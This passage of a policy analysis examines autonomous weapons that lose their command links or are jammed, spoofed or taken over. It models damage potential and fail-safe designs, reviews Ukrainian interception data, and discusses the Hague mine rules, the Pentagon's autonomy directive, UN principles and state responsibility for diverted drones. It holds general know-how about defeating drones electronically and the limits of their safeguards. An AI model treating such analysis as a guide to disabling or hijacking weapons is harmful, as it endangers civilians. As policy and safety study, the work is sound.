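These figures are a poor guide to how many drones became harmless. The head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's Ground Forces claims that jamming neutralises more than half of Russian aerial targets, according to Censor.NET's *More than 50% of enemy aerial targets are jammed by EW systems*. He says some of these lose control and others miss "by a considerable distance". A drone that misses a power station and explodes in a village therefore counts as neutralised. Decoys complicate the figures further, since they made up about 40% of the drones that Russia launched in October 2025, according to an analysis by the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung.

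An estimate also depends on whether it counts errors per engagement or per occasion on which an error was possible. Scharre notes that American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, in 18% of the system's 11 engagements in that war, a rate Army investigators called unacceptable. But 60 batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so there may have been millions of occasions on which a battery could have mistaken a friendly aircraft for a threat, and the failure rate per occasion was minute. Even a weapon that makes a wrong attack only once in a million encounters could make one in a single campaign, because a large fleet could have that many encounters.

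### Harm before people regain control

The event tree does not distinguish between weapons that keep attacking, although some can do far more harm than others. Scharre defines damage potential as the amount of damage a failing system could do before a person can correct it. It depends on the weapon's armament, speed of attack, reach and ammunition supply, and on the time until somebody intervenes or the weapon stops by itself. In his example, a bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs and a small drone armed with a pistol could both be fully autonomous, but the bomber's damage potential is far higher.

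He gives no formula, but a simple version is possible. If a weapon attacks *λ* wrong targets an hour, has *M* munitions and operates for *T* hours before anyone stops it, the number of wrong attacks is

the smaller of *M* and *λ* × *T*

A weapon that attacks very fast uses up its ammunition before an operator can react, so a command link and an attentive crew may make no difference. Scharre compares the operator to a driver who takes the wheel of a self-driving car at motorway speed in dense traffic, which he considers only an illusion of control.

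The next example, also with invented numbers, compares three designs for the same drone. The drone has four missiles and ten hours of fuel, and an altered target list makes it attack one wrong target every two hours. The first design has a command link and an independent fail-safe that disables the missiles after four hours. The second has a four-hour hardware timer but no link, and the third has neither.

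| Design | When the wrong attacks end | Wrong attacks per drone | Total for 100 drones with the same flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked, with an independent fail-safe | After 30 minutes if an abort order arrives, otherwise after 4 hours | 0.25 or 2 | 25 to 200 |
| Unlinked, with a timer | After 4 hours | 2 | 200 |
| Unlinked, without a timer | After 8 hours, when the missiles run out | 4 | 400 |

The last column covers the whole-fleet failure that Scharre asks militaries to consider. If abort orders arrive half the time, the first design averages about 1.1 wrong attacks per drone. But a jammer that blocks one drone's link will probably block its neighbours' too, so the fleet's total is likely to be near either 25 or 200. In the worst case short of a takeover, the link is useless and the first design does as much harm as the second.

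Takeovers change the ranking because an intruder can fire all four missiles within minutes, long before the timer runs out. If a strike on a target the intruder chose does five times as much harm as a random mistake, the linked drone is safer on average than the unlinked one with a timer only if fewer than about 5% of failures are takeovers. This assumes that nobody can take over the unlinked drone in flight. The third design is the worst of the three unless takeovers are common.

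The Pentagon faced a similar choice with LOCAAS, a small American weapon that could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack one by itself. Tests were successful, but the Pentagon never fielded it, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the American defence think tank CNAS. Pentagon leaders worried about unintended attacks, especially over larger areas or longer flights. The paper says a data link could have solved the problem but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. LOCAAS had limits on its search area and flight time, which officials evidently considered insufficient.

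They did accept CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that released a torpedo when its sonar detected an enemy submarine, with no further human involvement. CNAS considers the risk of an unintended attack extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. In the event tree, *E* was very small. But this argument assumes that the software works as designed, and a compromised mine might no longer ignore surface ships.

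Proposals from a related field support using an independent fail-safe. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reports on a NATO workshop about software that would defend military computers on its own. One proposal was to physically separate a system's weapons from the part that AI controls, so that even a rogue program could not reach them. Another was to run three versions of the software and act on a majority vote, which would help against a flaw in one version but not against a flaw that all three share.

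Damage potential leaves out the harm a weapon does by keeping people out of an area. A weapon that does not respond to its owner's commands can force troops and civilians to stay away even if it never attacks anyone. Scharre compares it to a "mad guard dog" and credits the researcher John Borrie with the idea that it could amount to accidental mining over a wide area. An event tree that counts only deaths and injuries will not include, for example, a farmer's loss of access to a field for a month.

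### Disabling, shooting down or attacking the source

A defender facing an autonomous weapon can disable it electronically, intercept it, or attack the place that launches or controls it.

| | Electronic disabling | Interception | Attack on the launch or control site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Often hard to confirm | Usually visible | Damage is visible, but weapons already launched may continue |
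| Debris | A whole weapon, perhaps live | Fragments, sometimes an intact warhead | At the site, including any stored munitions |
| Location | Often unpredictable | Partly the defender's choice | Usually enemy territory |
| Reversibility | Sometimes possible | Not possible | Not possible, though the enemy can rebuild |
| Escalation | Low if the weapon falls harmlessly, higher if it strays | Usually low over the defender's own territory | Highest |

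The best data are on interception. From 22 to 28 November 2026, Ukraine stopped nearly 1,600 of more than 1,900 Russian drones, or about 83%, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The figure includes drones stopped by electronic warfare. Ukraine destroyed 77% of the faster, jet-powered models.

Figures from two nights in the same month give some idea of how often stopped drones leave debris. On the night of 24 November, Ukraine stopped 73 of 96 drones, and the air force recorded strikes at 13 locations and debris at two (UA.News, *Russia attacked Ukraine with 96 drones, including 64 jet-powered ones*, 2026). On 29 November, it stopped 101 of 140, with strikes at 27 locations and debris at 13 more (UA.News, *On the night of November 29, air defense forces shot down*, 2026). Across both nights, there was about one debris location for every 12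 drones stopped and two strike locations for every three drones that got through.

These are preliminary counts from attacks that were still going on. Several drones can hit one place, and debris in a forest may go unreported. Even so, the counts suggest that debris from stopped drones causes far less damage than the drones would if they got through. Defenders can reduce the danger further by shooting drones down over open ground or water when they have the choice.

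Interception rates also change with the type of drone and the weather. Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine then began shooting down fewer drones, according to Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026* (2026). In October the interception rate was 89% for conventional Shaheds but 66% for jet-powered ones, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). The Star's *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone* (2026) describes an interceptor crew in the Kharkiv region that abandoned its mission one March night because its drones' cameras showed nothing but fog.

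Electronic disabling leaves more of the weapon intact. Trench Art (2025), a newsletter, reported from videos of an attack around Odesa that spoofing was tricking some Shaheds into landing. This is weak evidence, but any Shahed that landed this way could still be armed. A drone can also stray into a neighbouring country, as dozens did in 2026, which interception near the target would have avoided.

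Only attacking the source can stop weapons before they are built or take off. Russian drone launches fell from a record 8,150 in May 2026 to 5,749 in June. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) lists Ukrainian strikes on the drone industry as one possible reason, alongside depleted stocks, supply problems and production lines switching to jet-powered models, so it is unclear how much the strikes achieved. Russia is also building more than 20 drone shelters at the Gvardeyskoye airfield in occupied Crimea, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*, presumably in part to protect drones from attack on the ground.

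Attacking the control site is a poor choice against autonomous weapons already in the air, because the strike may kill the only people who could call them off.

The evidence on escalation is mostly theoretical. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) distinguish accidental escalation, where a state does something it did not intend, from inadvertent escalation, where it acts deliberately but does not know that it is crossing an opponent's red line. A disabled drone that crashes in a third country could cause accidental escalation, while an intrusion into a drone's control network could cause inadvertent escalation if the same network also serves nuclear forces. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, although accidents have often raised tensions. They also warn that somebody could hack an uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicle, and in that case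 even a successful attempt to disable it could look like the start of a larger attack.

The chance of stopping the weapon usually matters more than the danger from debris or a live wreck. In the event tree, a weapon that gets through has a 30% chance of hurting someone, a live wreck has a 1% chance, and 24% of stopped weapons stay live. If interception stops 80% of weapons, and debris has a 1% chance of hurting someone each time it does, disabling is safer when it stops more than about 78%. The two options need nearly the same success rate because a weapon that gets through is so much more dangerous than a wreck or falling debris. Debris and wrecks determine the choice only when the success rates are close or the weapon would come down somewhere crowded.

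### Can a defender rely on a cyber attack?

The case for cyber attack as the less destructive defence is strongest before launch. If the two sides later agree a ceasefire, the attacker may also be able to undo the damage, which is impossible after a missile strike. A cyber attack saves ammunition too. Ukraine has depleted its supply of expensive Western interceptors, according to *Drone Saturation*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. It has therefore relied more on electronic warfare that makes drones less accurate. CSIS also says that Russia has often tolerated losing more than 75% of its drones, so a cheap way to stop large numbers of them would be very valuable.

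The opposing argument is that a defender cannot count on the cyber attack working on the day. The weapons' owner may have repaired the flaw the night before, and the defender may find out only when the weapons arrive. Opponents also adapt to electronic attack. Frontliner reports that Russian drones now use radio modems that pass signals to one another, which makes jamming less effective. Russia's loss of Starlink in February 2026 is comparable to a cyber attack, because it disrupted many weapons at once without an explosion. ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) judged that the loss was already reducing Russia's ability to hit supply routes at longer ranges but was unlikely to halt the campaign. ISW still called on Ukraine and its partners to invest urgently in weapons that shoot drones down and in more electronic warfare.

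Cyber attacks and interceptors work well together. If a cyber attack stops 90 of 100 drones and interceptors stop 80% of the rest, only two get through, compared with 20 for interceptors alone. The defender needs only ten interceptors if it can tell which drones are still working, but otherwise it has to fire at all 100 to get the same result.

The danger is that a defender with a good cyber attack buys fewer interceptors. A 90% success rate could mean that the attack stops 90 drones out of 100 every night, or that it stops all 100 on nine nights and none on the tenth. Drones with the same software would probably be closer to the second pattern. On the tenth night, a defender with ten interceptors would stop eight drones and 92 would get through.

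## Rules on lost links, self-deactivation and cyber security

The number of weapons that stay live after a cyber attack depends partly on which safeguards their owners were required to build in. No treaty deals specifically with an autonomous weapon that has lost contact or been taken over by an intruder. The closest international rules date from 1907 and cover sea mines and torpedoes. The United States has published fairly detailed rules of its own.

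### Mines that break loose and torpedoes that miss

Drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 went on sinking ships after the fighting had ended. Governments responded with Hague Convention VIII, whose text the State Department has published. Its first article sets a condition for each of three weapons:

- An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.
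- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
- A torpedo must become harmless when it has missed its target.

The principle is that a weapon should make itself safe once it no longer does what its owner intended. Because the duty applies to the weapon's design, it protects people even when nobody can reach the weapon or send it an order.

Under the convention, if anchored mines are no longer under surveillance, the state that laid them must also tell shipowners and other governments where the danger is, as soon as military needs allow. Ukraine gave Romania a similar warning about the explosive boat that reached Constanța in June 2026, although the rule on anchored mines did not require it to.

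As a treaty, the convention has had little direct effect. It applies only if every country fighting in a war is a party, and Russia never became one. *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that Argentina, Bulgaria and Chile signed but lists no ratification for any of them. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on its history, the treaty has never strictly applied in any war. The convention also doesn't cover modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship's magnetism, sound or pressure. Parties without suitable mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible".

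The article nevertheless concludes that the convention has influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. The International Court of Justice relied on the same idea in 1986, when it held that the United States had breached the humanitarian principles behind the convention by mining Nicaraguan harbours without warning ships. The court did not apply the treaty itself.

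A drone can travel much farther in an hour than a drifting mine, so the one-hour rule, though the most tempting to copy for drones, would restrict them far less. A mine drifting at half a metre a second moves 1.8 kilometres in an hour. The loitering munition from the earlier example could fly 190 kilometres and attack a target on the way. To stay within 1.8 kilometres, the munition would have to become harmless about 34 seconds after losing contact. That is not much longer than the 10 to 20 second connection gaps that Ukrainian units experienced on Starshield without harm, so a rule this strict would waste many working weapons.

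The torpedo rule has a different weakness, which is that it depends on detecting a miss. A torpedo that runs past its target has clearly missed, and its motor soon stops. But a spoofed drone may dive on the wrong building while its software calculates that it has reached its target, so a mechanism triggered by a miss would never activate.

Weapons are also easier to make harmless at sea. A torpedo that floods and sinks in deep water is out of almost everyone's reach, while a drone in a field still contains explosive even if its fuze can no longer work. The convention does not define "harmless". A useful rule for drones would have to specify whether disabling the fuze is enough, and should probably limit the distance a weapon can travel as well as the time.

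### Limits in the American directive

In the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, the rule closest to the Hague principle limits the time and area of attacks. Testing must give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a period and area that match its commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

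When the command link is down, the weapon cannot get that input, so it has to stop attacking. However, the directive does not require it to end its flight or disable its warhead. The directive also sets no maximum number of hours or kilometres, so a commander who intends a weapon to search a large area for a day can set limits of that size and still comply.

The directive also requires designers to include "appropriate" safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cyber security, taking into account what could happen if an unauthorised person interfered with the weapon. Testers must repeat cyber tests during development. After later software changes, they must check that critical safety features still work.

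Before a weapon enters service, senior officials must also verify that its owner can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This would help an owner repair a fleet after an attack. But an intruder could also use a fast route for new software, so this requirement depends heavily on the cyber security requirement.

The directive has no numerical failure limits like the mine protocol's one in ten and one in 1,000. Such limits would be hard to set for cyber attacks because the chance of an intrusion depends on the opponent. They would be easier to set for a timer or a battery, which a buyer could test.

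A larger gap comes from how the Pentagon directive defines minimising failure, which is reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. This clearly covers a weapon that keeps attacking after it should have stopped, and one that an intruder has turned on its owner's troops. It is much less clear whether it covers a farmer stepping on a disabled drone a year later.

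The 2023 edition also keeps the earlier exclusion of mines and unexploded ordnance. A separate military safety standard, which the directive cites, deals with explosive hazards more generally. The directive therefore mostly covers weapons that are still attacking or under hostile control, with little on those that have stopped but remain armed.

### Choosing new targets after losing contact

The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense directive explicitly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications failed, the weapon would not select and attack targets that nobody had chosen beforehand. The 2023 edition no longer contains this explicit rule. The old wording appears in a document on the department's website, which makes it easy to mistake for the current rule.

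Removing the clause made only a limited difference. In 2012 it was one of the conditions for approving a weapon through the ordinary process, and weapons that did not meet those conditions needed approval from more senior officials. The definitions in the 2023 edition have a similar effect. A semi-autonomous weapon can skip the senior review only if its owner does not intend it to work autonomously in any mode.

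A drone programmed to choose its own targets when its link fails would normally need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again before it enters service. Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, called the directive's 2023 revision "not a major policy change", as Breaking Defense reported. He added that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

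The word "intended" makes the two editions differ in one important case. Suppose a programming mistake makes a semi-autonomous drone choose a new target after it loses contact. Nobody intended the drone to work autonomously, so the rule on autonomous modes does not apply. The 2012 clause required designers to prevent this failure, but the 2023 edition gives them only the general duty to minimise failures, which leaves a tester less to check.

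Some weapons that defend a base against fast attacks can skip the senior review if operators supervise them and they target only equipment. The directive's 2023 edition allows this even if the weapon is away from the base and connected to it by a network. By definition, the operators must be able to stop the weapon's attacks before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon fails. Jamming the network would remove that ability, and the directive has no separate rule for what the weapon should do if that happens.

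The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The weapon must still meet the requirements for cyber security and for limits of time and area, but the waiver removes a stage at which somebody outside the programme would have checked them. Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent.

### The update ordered in June 2026

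The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the revision was due by 3 September.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should contain. *Trump’s AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article published in the week of the deadline, also treated the update as still to come.

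*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published in December, describes plans for a headquarters that would bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes by October 2027. The article does not mention a new edition of the directive, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the article is about a different subject. The January 2023 edition remains the latest whose contents can be confirmed.

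The memorandum gives some idea of what a revision would have to include. It requires the Pentagon to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which American forces depend. This supports stronger protection against intrusion and would count against a stop switch controlled by the manufacturer, though one controlled only by the armed forces would still be acceptable. The rule might not cover a case like the Starlink restrictions in Ukraine, because a satellite network is not itself an AI system.

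The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An autonomous weapon with no command link is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of this requirement, because its owner can do neither once it is in the air. The Pentagon could argue that testing and time limits provide enough control, and the memorandum does not settle whether they do.

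It orders the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers, but does not tell it to loosen the limits on time and area. Arms Control Today reports that an earlier order on military AI implied the Pentagon would reassess its previous restraints. A looser directive is therefore possible. The president also ordered a classified annex, so some of the rules that affect compromised weapons may never become public.

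### The UN principles and the 2026 elements

In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, endorsed 11 guiding principles. One is that states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security, other safeguards, including cyber security against hacking and false data, and the risk that terrorists might obtain the weapons. Another is that states should assess and reduce risks throughout design, testing and deployment.

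These principles are not binding, and a state could "consider" cyber security and still decide against an expensive protection. None of the 11 mentions self-destruction, self-deactivation or what a weapon should do when it loses contact.

The experts' draft of December 2025, by contrast, covers both deactivation by people and automatic mechanisms. If a final agreement let states choose between the two, a weapon that could be deactivated only by radio order could comply, even though an attack on its command link would defeat the safeguard. Requiring at least one mechanism that works without the link would close this gap.

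In September 2026, the group reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement but left its legal status open, according to A News. The review conference in November gave the experts until the end of 2028 to develop the agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule.

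Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing the existing protocols, including the one on mines. States therefore missed a chance to discuss whether the mine protocol's self-destruction and self-deactivation limits should apply to other weapons.

The ICRC wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, as another report by A News explains. Such a ban would keep some dangerous designs out of service, but it would not by itself deal with a weapon that was predictable until an intruder tampered with it. To cover that case, an agreement would also need rules on how the weapon's safeguards work when its software cannot be trusted.

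### Who answers for a diverted weapon

An opponent's interference could send a state's drone off course, causing it to damage a power station in a third country, as may have happened at Auvere in March 2026. No international court appears to have ruled on a diverted drone, so lawyers have to work from general rules, mainly those in the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001.

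The launching state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including the decision to launch a drone that it later loses control of. But it owes reparation only if it has breached an obligation. Possible breaches include entering another country's airspace without permission and failing to take the feasible precautions that the laws of war require to protect civilians. "Feasible" roughly means practical in the circumstances, including the military ones.

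For a drone flying near a neutral border, such precautions might include a route further from the border, a second method of navigation and a timer that disables the fuze. A prompt warning on discovering the diversion would also count in the owner's favour. A state fighting in self-defence, as Ukraine is, must still take precautions. The commission left open how far self-defence excuses harm to third countries.

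The launching state could also plead *force majeure*, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that made it impossible to meet its obligation. The commission gave the example of a state's aircraft forced into foreign airspace by damage, loss of control or a storm. The plea fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if it had accepted the risk. A first diversion near a Russian port might well qualify. After dozens of drones had strayed, Ukraine could hardly call the jamming unforeseen, although it could still argue that no practical measure would have overcome it.

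The interfering state's legal position depends on what it did and what it knew. An intruder who takes control of a drone and flies it into a building has chosen the target, so the ordinary rules on attacks should apply as if the intruder had fired a missile. Jamming an incoming drone to protect a port is normally lawful defence. Cases between these two are harder, because the people running a transmitter may know that drones will cross the border but not choose where they go.

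The Corfu Channel case offers a partial answer. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court added that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

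By analogy, a state that knows its transmitters are sending armed drones into a neighbouring country may have a duty at least to warn that country. This extends the ruling a long way, since the mines lay in Albania's own waters, whereas a diverted drone belongs to somebody else. The treaty of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, prohibits harmful interference with other countries' radio services. But it is a weaker basis for a claim because it leaves states wide freedom over military transmitters.

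| Cause of the diversion | Case against the launching state | Case against the interfering state |
|---|---|---|
| Planning mistake or technical fault | Strongest, if reasonable precautions would have prevented it | None |
| Jamming to protect a target | Depends on precautions and on how predictable the jamming was | Unsettled, stronger if it knew of the danger and gave no warning |
| Spoofing meant to push drones over a border | Weaker, but it still had to take precautions | Strong, if someone can prove the intention |
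| Takeover and a deliberate strike | Mainly whether it left the weapon badly protected | Strongest |

Proof is likely to be the hardest part of any claim. In the Corfu Channel case, the court let Britain rely on indirect evidence because Albania alone controlled the area, but the evidence had to leave no reasonable doubt. A neighbour of Russia could make the same argument about transmitters on Russian soil. The Finnish inquiry suggests that such evidence can identify jamming as a cause but not the intention behind it.

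If both states are at fault, the country that suffered the damage might be able to claim its whole loss from either one, though not twice. Albania had to pay for the British losses in full, even though somebody else may have laid the mines. The law is much less clear on how two responsible states should divide the cost. A claim also needs a court that both sides accept, which is unlikely during a war.

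Autonomy also makes it less certain who is responsible. A diverted weapon might search for targets and attack a radar in the wrong country. The interference put it there, but its owner wrote the target description and decided whether to include a fail-safe. The interfering state would argue that the owner's choices caused the harm, and the owner would reply that the weapon would never have detected that radar without the interference.

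The quality of the fail-safe could matter in such a dispute. If an inexpensive hardware timer would have disabled the warhead before it reached the border, the owner would struggle to argue that it had taken every feasible precaution. The owner would have a much better defence if an intruder had deliberately defeated a good independent fail-safe.
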